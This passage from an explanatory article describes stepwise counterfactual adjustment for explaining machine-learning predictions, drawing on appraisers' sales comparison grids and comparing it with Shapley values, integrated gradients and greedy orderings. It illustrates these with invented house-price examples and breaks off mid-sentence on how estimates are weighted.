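# Explaining a model's prediction by stepwise counterfactual adjustment from a known example

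## From a known example to a new case: the idea of stepwise adjustment

Stepwise counterfactual adjustment explains why a machine-learning model gives the output it does for a particular input. It starts with a similar case whose outcome is already known, such as a house that sold last spring, and changes that case a little at a time until it matches the new one. The explanation lists each change and the amount by which it changes the model's output. The technique is one of the example-based methods in explainable AI (XAI), which people without technical training tend to prefer to charts and formulas. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, adapts an old practice in property appraisal to AI models.

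The method treats a trained model as a function that takes a list of attributes *x* (for a house, perhaps floor area, age, build quality and distance to downtown) and returns a value *ŷ* = *f*(*x*), here a price. The function may contain thousands of learned numbers that nobody can usefully interpret, but the method only needs the ability to run it on any input, including houses that don't exist.

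The *subject* is the new case whose prediction needs explaining. A *comparable* is a known example, with a known outcome, from which an explanation starts. A *counterfactual* is a hypothetical input that someone makes by changing attributes of a real one: the same house with a second bathroom, say. A *path*, or *trace*, is an ordered sequence of inputs *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that runs from the comparable (*x*₀) to the subject (*x*ₙ), with a value *v* at each. Every counterfactual on the way is a *stop*, and the change of attributes between two consecutive stops is a *step*. The *adjustment* is the change in value that the explanation puts down to a step, so that

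*v*ₙ = *v*₀ + (*v*₁ − *v*₀) + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) + … + (*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁).

As arithmetic this is trivially true. The hard part is getting the values in between, and getting them to agree with *f*.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the usual counterfactual explanation, which *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) still treats as the classic form. This kind of explanation looks for the smallest change to the subject that would give a different outcome. For example, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Stepwise adjustment starts with two real cases, the known example and the new case, and uses counterfactuals to explain the difference in value between them, whether or not any decision changes along the way.

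### The appraiser's grid

One standard way to value a house is to look at what similar houses sold for and correct each price for the differences. Appraisers lay this out in a sales comparison grid, a spreadsheet with the subject in one column, the comparables in the others and a row for each attribute. Zhang and colleagues modelled their own screen on such a grid, Grayson Central Appraisal District's *Residential Sales Comparison Grid (Model)* (2024), from a tax-appraisal office in Texas. The office's rule is that the appraiser always adjusts the comparable's price towards the subject and never touches the subject. Where the comparable is better, its price comes down; where it is worse, its price goes up. The office's example looks like this, in dollars:

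| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 | Comparable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 360,000 | 400,000 | 389,350 |
| Land | −394 | +384 | −1,641 |
| Construction class | 0 | −17,002 | 0 |
| Condition | −3,154 | −10,685 | +3,440 |
| Living area, garage, porches etc. | −11,636 | −30,609 | −51,350 |
| Net adjustment | −15,184 | −57,912 | −49,551 |
| Indicated value of the subject | 344,816 | 342,088 | 339,799 |

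The sale prices span $40,000, but the indicated values span only about $5,000, with a mean of $342,234. This narrowing is most of the method's appeal, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. All three comparables are larger than the subject, so the floor-area corrections all go in the same direction, and an error in the office's price per square foot would not average out.

The grid is also a close precursor of XAI in its purpose, which is to justify a statistical model's output to a layperson. According to Grayson Central Appraisal District's *Residential Comp Sales Grid Explained*, the office first values houses with mass-appraisal models that draw on all comparable sales, then presents a grid of only the most similar houses when an owner appeals. The owner can then check the official figure ($338,840 in the example, slightly under the lowest indicated value) against a handful of actual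 sales.

The adjusted prices depend on the rates used. Dividing the living-area adjustments in the Grayson example by the differences in area gives about $70 a square foot for Comparables 1 and 3, and about $74 for Comparable 2, which has the better construction class, so the rate varies even within one small grid. Collin Central Appraisal District's *Residential Sales Comparison Grid (Model)* (2013), from another Texas office, also ties the rate to the comparable through a "size adjustment factor", although in its sample the factor is about $87 for all three houses.

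Fannie Mae, a large US mortgage company, sets rules for the appraisals behind its loans. Its *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) requires adjustments to reflect how the market reacts to a difference between houses. It gives the example of an appraiser who wrongly applies a rule of thumb of $20 a square foot when market analysis indicates $100. The ideal comparable would need no adjustment, but such a house rarely exists. Fannie Mae does not limit the size of adjustments, but it requires the final figure to lie within the range of the adjusted prices. *Comparable Sales* (2025) asks for at least three closed sales.

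Zhang and colleagues keep the layout but change where the rates come from. An appraiser's rates describe buyers, but the researchers estimate theirs from the model's outputs alone, so the rates in *Comparables XAI* describe the model. A rate that looks absurd to an estate agent may therefore be an accurate description of a bad model.

### One linear adjustment, and where it goes wrong

In an invented example, a ten-year-old comparable property with 1,200 square feet of floor area sold for $400,000, and the model also predicts $400,000 for it. The subject property has 1,500 square feet and is 30 years old. The adjustment rates are $100 per square foot and minus $1,000 per year of age.

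- Floor area: 300 × $100 = +$30,000
- Age: 20 × −$1,000 = −$20,000

The net adjustment is +$10,000, so the estimate for the subject is $410,000. This calculation needs no intermediate points between the comparable and the subject. Each attribute takes one multiplication, and because the rates are constant, the order of the attributes doesn't matter.

Leaving age aside, suppose the model's price rises by $100 per square foot up to 2,000 square feet and by $40 per square foot after that. A flat rate of $100 is exactly right for a subject of 1,500 square feet. For one of 2,200 it gives $500,000 where the model gives $488,000, and for one of 3,000 it gives $580,000 where the model gives $520,000. The error is $60 for every square foot above 2,000. No other single rate works for all three houses, because a rate low enough for the largest would undervalue the smallest.

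Adding a stop at 2,000 square feet fixes this. The step from 1,200 to 2,000 adds 800 × $100 = $80,000, and the step from 2,000 to 3,000 adds 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. Adding both to the starting price of $400,000 gives $520,000, which matches the model's prediction.

Straight-line adjustment goes wrong when the function bends between the comparable and the house being valued. If a near-identical house were always available as a starting point, straight-line adjustment would work well and there would be little reason for tracing. Zhang and colleagues argue that there often isn't one. They interviewed five property professionals, one of whom complained of always struggling to find enough relevant examples. Another said that adjustments "can be non-linear, context-dependent, and sometimes require subjective judgment".

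A slope can mislead much more than in the example above. Wachter and colleagues drew a wavy score curve and fitted straight lines around the same point on it, over ranges of different widths. Some of the lines rose and others fell. When they extended a line with the curve's exact slope at that point until it reached a score of −10, the true score there was 91.5. They compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out northward may double back.

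### Four ways of using the same examples

Zhang and colleagues compare four ways of valuing the subject from a set of comparables. We can illustrate all four with the invented model by adding a second comparable, a house of 2,700 square feet at $508,000, and giving the subject 2,200 square feet. The model also predicts $508,000 for the second comparable, and it predicts $488,000 for the subject.

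**Averaging.** The simplest way is to make no corrections and take a weighted average of the known values,

(*ρ*₁*y*₁ + *ρ*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + …),

where *y* is a comparable's value and *ρ* its similarity to the subject. With equal weights the two houses average $454,000. This assumes that similar cases have similar values, which is reasonable when the cases really are similar.

**Regression across the comparables** fits a single straight line through them and reads the subject's price off that line. The line through the two houses rises $72 per square foot, a rate that holds nowhere in the model, and gives an estimate of $472,000. More attributes add a further problem. Zhang and colleagues' house-price data has six, so a linear fit has six rates and a constant, and with fewer than seven comparables, infinitely many sets of rates fit every one perfectly. The estimate may still be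 tolerable, but it would be unwise to read much into any individual rate.

**Linear adjustment from each comparable** uses the appraiser's grid, with rates estimated from the model by a method called LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many variations of one input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight. The fit describes the model near that input and may not hold further away. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit.

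Zhang and colleagues fit one such model around each comparable and apply it to the subject. In the invented case, the smaller house, at $100 per square foot, gives an estimate of $500,000. The larger one, at $40 per square foot, gives $508,000 − $20,000 = $488,000, and the average of the two is $494,000.

A stepwise trace adjusts the price of each comparable separately, and the rate can change at each step. The smaller house's price rises by $80,000 up to the size where the rate drops, then by another $8,000 at the lower rate. The larger house's price falls by $20,000, all at the lower rate. Both adjusted prices are $488,000.

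| | From the 1,200 sq ft house | From the 2,700 sq ft house | Estimate | Gap from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 400,000 | 508,000 | 454,000 | −34,000 |
| Regression | one line for both | one line for both | 472,000 | −16,000 |
| Linear adjustment | 500,000 | 488,000 | 494,000 | +6,000 |
| Stepwise trace | 488,000 | 488,000 | 488,000 | 0 |

The last row shows zero because the example's model consists of two straight pieces and the stop sits exactly where they meet. With real models, Zhang and colleagues have to fit their chain of straight segments to the predictions, which leaves some error. The row for linear adjustment shows more generally that an average can hide errors. The two comparables differ by $12,000 on the same model's output for the same house, so at least one of the local rates must have become inaccurate between its comparable and the house. A reader who saw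 only the average of $494,000 would not know this.

Zhang and colleagues' interface shows one adjusted price per comparable, with optional columns for the intermediate steps. In one example, the comparable is a house that sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800. Raising its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800. Moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800, which brings the adjusted price to $570,700. The adjustments start from the sale price rather than the model's prediction for that house, $554,400, so the adjusted price need not match the model's prediction for the subject house, $504,600.

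The last step is odd because a twentieth of a mile adds more than half as much as 270 square feet of living area takes away. This would not be visible from the net adjustment of −$29,300 alone. We can't tell from the columns alone whether the jump is in the model or only in the segments fitted to it. Finding out requires running the model on the houses at either end of the step.

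## What the endpoints fix and what the order of steps decides

Suppose each adjustment is exactly the change in the model's output between two consecutive stops. Every stop in the middle of the path then appears twice in the sum, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

[*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)] + [*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁)] + … + [*f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*ₙ₋₁)] = *f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*₀).

The adjustments add up to the model's output at the subject minus its output at the comparable. Researchers in attribution, the task of dividing a prediction among the attributes behind it, call this property *completeness*. It holds for any number of steps in any order, even if the path passes through unrealistic houses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, call it "necessary but not sufficient", because the total can be right even when individual adjustments are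 wrong.

### The total and the residual

Since a trace starts from the comparable's known outcome *y*, exact adjustments give a final estimate of

*y* + *f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*ₙ) + [*y* − *f*(*x*₀)].

The term in brackets is the *residual*, the comparable's known outcome minus the model's prediction for it. This error carries over to the subject in full, regardless of which stops are chosen.

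This gives a quick check on any trace. In the interface example from *Comparables XAI*, the $600,000 comparable has a residual of $45,600. Adding that to the model's prediction for the subject, $504,600, gives $550,200, and exact adjustments must end there regardless of the order of the steps. The screen shows $570,700. If the screenshot shows real output, the extra $20,500 is error in the fitted segments, and reordering the steps would not remove it. The gap is larger for the other comparable on the same screen, which sold for $710,000 against a prediction of $630,000. Exact adjustments would end at $584,600, but the screen shows $662,300.

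Whether the residual should carry over depends on its cause. If the comparable sold for more than the model predicted because its street is unusually quiet, and the subject is on the same street, the residual adds useful information that the model lacks. If the buyer overpaid, carrying the residual over makes the estimate for the subject too high. Exact traces from different comparables give different estimates only because their residuals differ. Here the estimates would differ by $34,400.

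### Dividing the total

The order of the steps changes how the total difference is divided among the attributes. For example, an invented model prices a house, in thousands of dollars, at *f* = 40 × area × grade, where area is in thousands of square feet and grade is a score for build quality. The comparable has an area of 2 and a grade of 5, so its price is 400. The subject has an area of 3 and a grade of 7, so its price is 840, and the difference to explain is 440.

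| | Area | Grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area first | 40 × 1 × 5 = 200 | 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 | 440 |
| Grade first | 40 × 1 × 7 = 280 | 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 | 440 |
| Average of both orders | 240 | 200 | 440 |

Every number in the area-first and grade-first rows is an actual change in the model's output. But a reader who sees only the area-first trace would conclude that grade accounts for more of the difference, while one who sees only the grade-first trace would conclude that area does.

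The order matters because area and grade interact. The extra area alone would add 200 to the comparable's price and the better grade alone would add 160, for a total of 360. Making both changes adds another 80, because the extra thousand square feet is then priced at grade 7 instead of grade 5. The stepwise method credits the whole 80 to whichever attribute changes last.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) states the general rule that when the endpoints are fixed, any credit one attribute gains from a change of path must come from the others. If the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of each attribute, the path makes no difference, even if those functions are sharply nonlinear. For example, a price per square foot that drops at 2,000 square feet makes straight-line adjustment inaccurate, but it does not by itself make the order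 of steps matter.

Order dependence can also disappear when changes are measured on a different scale. In the invented model, the extra area raises the price by 50% and the better grade raises it by 40%, in either order (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, and 400 × 2.1 = 840). Percentages would therefore be better for explaining this model, though few trained models are so purely multiplicative.

In a more realistic model, the order can change the sign of an adjustment. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on passengers of the *Titanic*. They then explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival. They started from the average prediction and fixed the boy's attributes one at a time. Being male took off 19 percentage points. When they fixed ticket class next, second class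 took off another 6.6 points, and his age then added 81.2. When they fixed age before class, age added 26.6 and second class added 48. The three adjustments total 55.6 points in either order, but the effect of class changes sign because the first order compares second-class males, mostly adults, with males in general, while the second compares a small boy in second class with small boys in general, most of whom travelled in third.

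It is less clear how common such cases are. Gosiewska and Biecek searched for interactions in 5,600 explanations, from four models on each of 28 data sets, and report that about 71% contained one. The counts in their tables come to only about 36%, or 44% if we leave out the models that are additive by construction. Those additive models still produced 205 explanations with apparent interactions, which they attribute to correlations in the data. They define each contribution as a change in the average prediction over cases that share the attributes fixed so far, so correlated attributes can make the order matter even in an additive model. This does not happen on a path between two specific houses, where the values come from *f* alone.

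### Averaging the orders, or moving everything at once

If no order deserves priority, one answer is to use them all. The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players, does this. With *n* attributes there are *n*! possible orders. For each order, we record how much the output changes when attribute *i* moves from the comparable's value to the subject's, and then take the average:

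*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*f*(just after *i* moves) − *f*(just before *i* moves)], summed over all orders.

For the invented house, this gives 240 to area and 200 to grade, so each attribute gets half of the interaction. The calculation takes little computation for a short list of attributes. Zhang and colleagues' house data has six attributes, which can be ordered in 720 ways, but the model only needs to be run on 2⁶ = 64 distinct mixtures of the two houses. Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 attributes in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Beyond that, a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate.

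*Integrated gradients* has no order. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for neural networks. All attributes move together along the straight line from the comparable *c* to the subject *s*, so that at time *t* each has covered the same fraction *t* of its distance. The credit for attribute *i* is its total distance times the average slope of the model in that attribute along the line:

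IGᵢ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)(*c* + *t*(*s* − *c*)) d*t*.

In the house example, area at time *t* is 2 + *t* and grade is 5 + 2*t*. The slope in area is 40 × grade, which averages 40 × 6 = 240 along the line, and area moves by 1, so its credit is 240. The slope in grade is 40 × area, which averages 100, and grade moves by 2, so its credit is 200. The integral is complete for any reasonably smooth model, but approximating it with a finite number of points leaves a small numerical error.

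Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are closely related. As *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains, when only one attribute is changing, its integral equals the change in the function, so no calculus is needed. If the comparable and the subject are opposite corners of a box, integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over the *n*! routes along the edges, where only one attribute changes at a time.

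Here the diagonal and the zigzags agree because the interaction is a plain product of the two distances. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that they can differ when the distances are raised to higher powers. If the change in output is *a*ᵖ × *b*^q, where *a* and *b* are the distances moved, the Shapley value splits it equally and integrated gradients splits it in the ratio *p* to *q*. In their extreme example, with powers of 100 and 1, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to the attribute with the larger power. The difference is smaller if the house model becomes 10 × area² × grade. Of the total change of 430, the Shapley value gives area 300 and integrated gradients gives it about 303.

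The gap can be much wider when a function has a sharp corner. Sundararajan and colleagues take *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, and move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the diagonal, *x*₁ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole change of 1. On the zigzag routes, raising the first number leaves the output at 0, so the number that moves second receives the 1. Averaged over the two orders, each number gets a half. They admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

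### What the axioms settle

Researchers have tried to remove this subjectivity by listing properties, or axioms, that a fair division should have, and proving that only one method has them all. Shapley's list has four:

- **Completeness.** The credits add up to the total.
- **Linearity.** The explanation of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their explanations.
- **Dummy.** An attribute that never affects the output gets nothing.
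- **Symmetry.** Two attributes that always contribute equally get equal credit.

The uniqueness proof breaks any problem into simple payoffs that appear only when a certain group of attributes is in place, like the 80 in the house example. Symmetry requires an equal split within each group, and linearity adds the pieces back together. The proof uses only the model's outputs at the corners of the box. Integrated gradients satisfies close counterparts of all four axioms, but the uniqueness result does not apply to it because it also uses outputs from the interior.

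For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found counterexamples. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable attributes share the same start and end values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored the uniqueness result by also requiring that a change of units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the credits unchanged. The path must then keep the same shape for every pair of endpoints, and together with symmetry this leaves only the straight line. Their result covers *monotone* paths, on which each attribute only moves towards its final value.

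The Shapley value also passes the symmetry and unit tests. Only the theorem's single-path requirement excludes it, and that requirement seems more like a preference for simplicity than a principle of fairness. Comparing the two methods' weaknesses helps in choosing between them.

Suppose a model prices a house at the cube of its total floor area, and the path starts from zero area and adds one unit on the ground floor and three upstairs. The predicted price rises from 0 to 64. Integrated gradients attributes 16 to the ground floor and 48 to the upper floor, which is 16 per unit on both. The Shapley value attributes 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit on the ground floor and 15 per unit upstairs. Integrated gradients seems clearly better here, because a unit of area has the same effect in the model on either floor.

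But integrated gradients depends on the scale used for each attribute. If the running example stored area as a logarithm, the straight line would pass through different houses, and the split would change from 240 and 200 to about 243 and 197, even though every prediction stayed the same. The Shapley value would not change, because the corners of the box are the same houses on either scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

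### Curved paths

There are many routes besides the diagonal and the zigzags. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several from work on images, including paths that gradually sharpen a blurred picture, paths that avoid steep regions of the model, and paths that stay close to real data. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* treats the choice of path as the main open problem. Its central theorem shows that once a smooth path is fixed, a short list of axioms leaves only one way to divide the credit, the same integral of slope times movement. To choose the path, the paper looks for the most efficient way to transport a whole distribution of reference inputs into the distribution of real data.

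Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the individual paths in the ideal version of that scheme are straight lines. In effect, the principle selects a starting point for each input. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether curvature helps in practice, using image classifiers and two generative models that supply curved paths. They straightened each path while keeping its endpoints, then compared the attributions on 48 combinations of data, classifier and measure for each generative model. For the diffusion model, the straight lines did better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other model, they did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in 25.

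Changing the starting point had a larger effect than changing the path. Averaging straight lines from 16 random starting images beat averaging 16 different paths from one starting image in 40 of 48 comparisons. Most of these measures score how well an attribution picks out the pixels that matter to a classifier, so they are weak evidence about a six-row table of house attributes. Still, they suggest that choosing the comparable carefully may help more than adjusting the shape of the path.

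Curved paths are risky for this kind of explanation because they need not be monotone. In the model 40 × area × grade, suppose both houses have an area of 2 and the grade rises from 5 to 7. The direct step assigns 160 to grade. A detour could enlarge the house to 3 (+200), raise the grade (+240), and shrink the house back to 2 (−280). The total is still 160, but area now has an adjustment of −80 although the houses are the same size, which would be hard to defend to a reader comparing them. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noted that some of the guarantees in the original paper hold only for monotone paths.

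### Greedy orders

Averages are hard to present as a sequence of steps because no single intermediate house corresponds to them. Several tools therefore use one order, chosen by a rule.

The *break-down plot* is a waterfall chart that starts at the average prediction and adds one bar per attribute. Staniak and Biecek (2018) implemented it in R and describe it in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*. A greedy rule sets the order, either by adding the attribute with the largest effect at each step or by starting from the full prediction and removing the least important attribute at each step. In one of their examples, a model of wine quality, the two strategies ordered the attributes differently but gave consistent contributions, as expected when interactions are weak.

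Gosiewska and Biecek's later version, iBreakDown, also checks for interactions. It measures the effect of each attribute alone and the interaction of each pair, sorts all of these by size, and works down the list. A pair with a strong enough interaction gets a joint bar, as age and ticket class do for the boy on the *Titanic*. For the invented house, with the comparable as the starting point, the list would be area 200, grade 160, interaction 80. Area and grade would each be handled before the interaction, so the pair would get no joint bar. The trace would give area 200 and grade 240, so area would get the smaller adjustment even though it goes first because its effect alone is larger.

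*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) combines a greedy rule with the diagonal path (PIG stands for path integrated gradients). The method runs integrated gradients, selects the attributes with the highest scores, fixes those at their final values, and runs integrated gradients again on the rest. It is designed to handle redundant attributes. If a data set contains five copies of one informative attribute and the model responds only to the largest of them, integrated gradients gives all five the same score, and they can take all of the top five places. Once Greedy PIG has fixed one copy, the others add nothing further to the prediction.

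Its scores are not adjustments, however. In the house example, the first round scores area at 240 and grade at 200, so the algorithm records area's score and fixes area. The next round changes only grade, which raises the price from 600 to 840, and records another 240. The scores add up to 480, which is 40 too many, because area's score already includes half of the interaction and grade's score includes all of it. This matters little for Axiotis and colleagues' purpose, which is to find a few attributes that account for a prediction. Anyone who uses the order for a stepwise explanation should recalculate each adjustment as the difference in price between one stop and the next.

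### Reasons for choosing an order

A greedy rule makes the order of steps reproducible, but this is a weak reason to prefer one division of the interaction over another. A better reason has to come from outside the model, and the most developed proposal is to have the steps follow causal order.

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom and let the user weight some orders more than others. The other three axioms still hold for any choice of weights. In their main example, a neural network predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight attributes, on the grounds that these four can influence education or marital status but not the reverse. Sex then received the largest value of any attribute, though its ordinary Shapley value was relatively small.

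That jump would not occur in a trace between two houses. Frye and colleagues average over people who share the attributes known so far, so learning someone's sex also changes their likely occupation and working hours, and the method attributes the effects of those changes to sex. A stepwise trace changes one attribute at a time and holds the others fixed, so causal order can affect it only through interactions inside *f*.

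A full causal diagram does not settle the order of steps either. Frye and colleagues describe one approach that favours root causes and another that favours immediate causes, and the two require opposite orders. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that asymmetric values treat an intermediate variable inconsistently, depending on whether the attributes cause the outcome or the outcome causes the attributes. In *Paris as a 15-Minute City* (2026), a study of travel choices, assuming a causal order raised the credit for car ownership, barely changed it for bicycle ownership, and lowered it for nearby amenities. The researchers could not tell whether the drop for amenities reflected a real relationship or just the method's sensitivity to correlated inputs.

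Professional custom is a more modest but perhaps more practical reason. A participant with a real-estate background told Zhang and colleagues that changing one attribute at a time fits appraisal practice and made the trace much easier to accept. This supports the zigzag over the diagonal, but it doesn't settle whether area or grade should go first. The fitting objective in *Comparables XAI* doesn't fix that order either, so the traces from two comparables may adjust the same attributes in different sequences. Part of any difference between their area adjustments could then be due to order alone. A standard sequence, like the rows of an appraiser's grid, would not be any truer, but it would remove this source of confusion.

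Without an outside reason to prefer one order, an explanation can at least show how much each contribution depends on the order. Gosiewska and Biecek draw random orders and add error bars to show the spread of each contribution. For the invented house, the full range would be 200 to 280 for area and 160 to 240 for grade. These ranges overlap so much that we cannot tell from the model alone which attribute mattered more.

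## Choosing the starting examples and combining their estimates

Every trace starts from a comparable that somebody has to choose. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang and colleagues take the comparables as given, but they suggest criteria for future selection methods, including closeness to the subject, recency and good coverage of the range of cases. The choice matters a great deal because the comparable's attributes determine which steps the trace needs, and its sale price goes directly into the estimate.

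### Distance between two houses

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measure how far a comparable is from the subject with the *Manhattan distance* on standardised attributes. This takes the difference in each attribute, ignores its sign, divides it by the attribute's standard deviation *σ* (its typical spread across the data), and adds up the results:

*d*(*c*, *s*) = Σ |*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ| / *σ*ᵢ.

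Without the division, 300 square feet would count for far more than two bathrooms, because a square foot is a small unit. We now apply the formula to the two comparables from the interface example, using invented standard deviations. Grade and age are the same for all three houses.

| | Standard deviation | $600,000 house: difference | Standardised | $710,000 house: difference | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
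| Living area (sq ft) | 900 | 270 | 0.30 | 490 | 0.54 |
| Bathrooms | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Condition | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Miles to downtown | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Distance | | | 1.85 | | 1.19 |

The $710,000 house comes out closer, which fits the similarity scores on the screen (54% against 46%). But most of the $600,000 house's distance comes from a single point of condition, which changes the price on the screen by only $2,800. If we add up the absolute dollar adjustments instead, they total $124,400 for the $600,000 house and $149,700 for the $710,000 house, so the $600,000 house is closer.

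Standardising wrongly treats one standard deviation of every attribute as equally important. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes a common variant that divides by the median absolute deviation, which a few mansions in the data would barely affect, but it has the same problem. A better remedy is to weight each difference by its price rate, so that distance is in dollars. In *Error Trade-offs in Selection of Comparable Sales for Residential Valuations*, Kummerow credits this idea to Vandell's *Optimal Comparable Selection and Weighting in Real Property Valuation* (1991) and favours it because physical differences don't matter if buyers ignore them. In an explanation, the rates would come from the model, which can help reveal its mistakes. If the model wrongly gives condition a rate of zero, dollar distance will let in comparables in any state of repair,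 and the reader will see a $0 adjustment beside a large difference.

The measure of similarity can also be learned from data. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal*, Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that turns each property into a list of numbers. Their method searches the geographically nearest properties for those whose lists best match the subject's, then averages their prices, giving better matches more weight. With few comparables, in four of five data sets this predicted prices better than taking the nearest properties on the map. The exception was Porto Alegre in Brazil, where 30.5% of properties had the same price as their closest neighbour. The basic version makes no adjustments, so it learns which properties have similar prices, which may not be the easiest ones to adjust.

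Close matches may be scarce whatever measure is used. Keane and Smyth counted attribute differences between pairs of cases from different classes in 20 standard data sets. In nearly all of them, pairs that differed in only one or two attributes made up less than 1% of the total, and treating values within 1% of each other as equal raised that share only a little. These percentages somewhat overstate the difficulty, since a subject needs only a few close matches among thousands of possible ones. Their *explanatory coverage*, the set of cases that at least one other case can explain, is more relevant here.

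Coverage also matters within a single grid. If the Grayson example included a house smaller than the subject, some of the error in the floor-area rate would cancel out.

### Recency and ease of adjustment

Fannie Mae normally wants sales from the last 12 months, but it accepts that a nine-month-old sale with one adjustment for time may be better than a one-month-old sale that needs several adjustments. A trace can only make the time adjustment if the model has the sale date as an input. Zhang and colleagues' house-price model doesn't include it, so any change in the market since the sale ends up in the residual.

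In Fannie Mae's example, ease of adjustment takes priority over one kind of similarity. There is a general version of this idea in *case-based reasoning*, an older branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving a past one and modifying its solution. Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, built it into Déjà Vu, a system that designs control software for vehicles carrying steel around a mill. Déjà Vu first discards past cases that it has no rules for adapting. For each case left, it matches every difference from the new problem to a rule that can handle it and estimates the work involved. It then checks for side effects, such as a faster vehicle running out of power, and picks the case that needs the least work overall.

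In a test with 45 past cases from one mill layout, this method found the most adaptable case every time, while ordinary similarity found it 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, ordinary similarity fell to 12%, because it favoured cases from the same layout even when one from another layout was easier to adapt. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the method chooses cases using the system's own adaptation rules, but the failure of ordinary similarity is striking. Leake and Ye's *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths* discusses a system that chains several adaptations together, much like a trace, and that system also needs a way to recover when similarity is a poor guide to adaptability.

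The same thing can happen with houses. In the invented model whose rate drops from $100 to $40 per square foot at 2,000 square feet, suppose the subject has 2,100. A comparable of 1,900 square feet is only 200 away, but the path to it crosses the bend and needs two steps. A comparable of 2,500 square feet is twice as far away but needs only one step. For a method that runs the model anyway, checking each candidate for bends would take little extra computation. Bends shouldn't be the only criterion, though. Fannie Mae likewise says that the number or size of adjustments must not be the sole basis for judging whether a comparable is acceptable.

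Adjusting a very close comparable can make the estimate worse. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features*, estimated people's ages from photographs by retrieving a similar face and adjusting its known age. Adjustment cut the average error from 9.58 years to 8.14 when they retrieved faces with a simple similarity measure, but raised it from 7.49 to 7.86 when they used a better, trained measure. They had trained the adjustments on random pairs of faces, so the adjustments worked better across large differences than small ones. A fitted trace carries a similar risk when its fitting error is larger than the real difference in price between two near-identical houses.

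### Oddly priced comparables

A comparable can be close, recent and easy to adjust and still be a bad starting point, because its entire residual carries over into the estimate. In the same invented model, a perfect trace from the 1,200-square-foot comparable to a 2,200-square-foot subject adds $88,000. If the comparable's owner sold it to a relative for $340,000 instead of the predicted $400,000, the estimate is $428,000, which is $60,000 below the model's prediction for the subject.

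Using only comparables with small residuals would make the model look better than it is. The house-price model in *Comparables XAI* has an average error of $107,800, and a grid in which every comparable sold within a few thousand dollars of its prediction would hide this. Kummerow suspects that Vandell chose the ten sales in his worked example this way. It seems safer to exclude or adjust a sale for reasons that don't depend on the model. For instance, Fannie Mae allows foreclosures as comparables but requires the appraiser to consider differences in condition and any stigma.

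Another option is to start from the model's prediction for the comparable instead of its sale price. The residual then disappears, and every exact trace ends at the model's prediction for the subject. Kummerow shows the equivalent result for appraisal, where all comparables give the regression's own answer if we start from their predicted prices and adjust them with the same regression's rates. This is fine for explaining the model, but the agreement between comparables is then no evidence that the price is right, and the explanation no longer includes a number from an actual sale.

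### Weighting the estimates

Zhang and colleagues combine the adjusted prices with the similarity-weighted average described earlier. On their screen the calculation is

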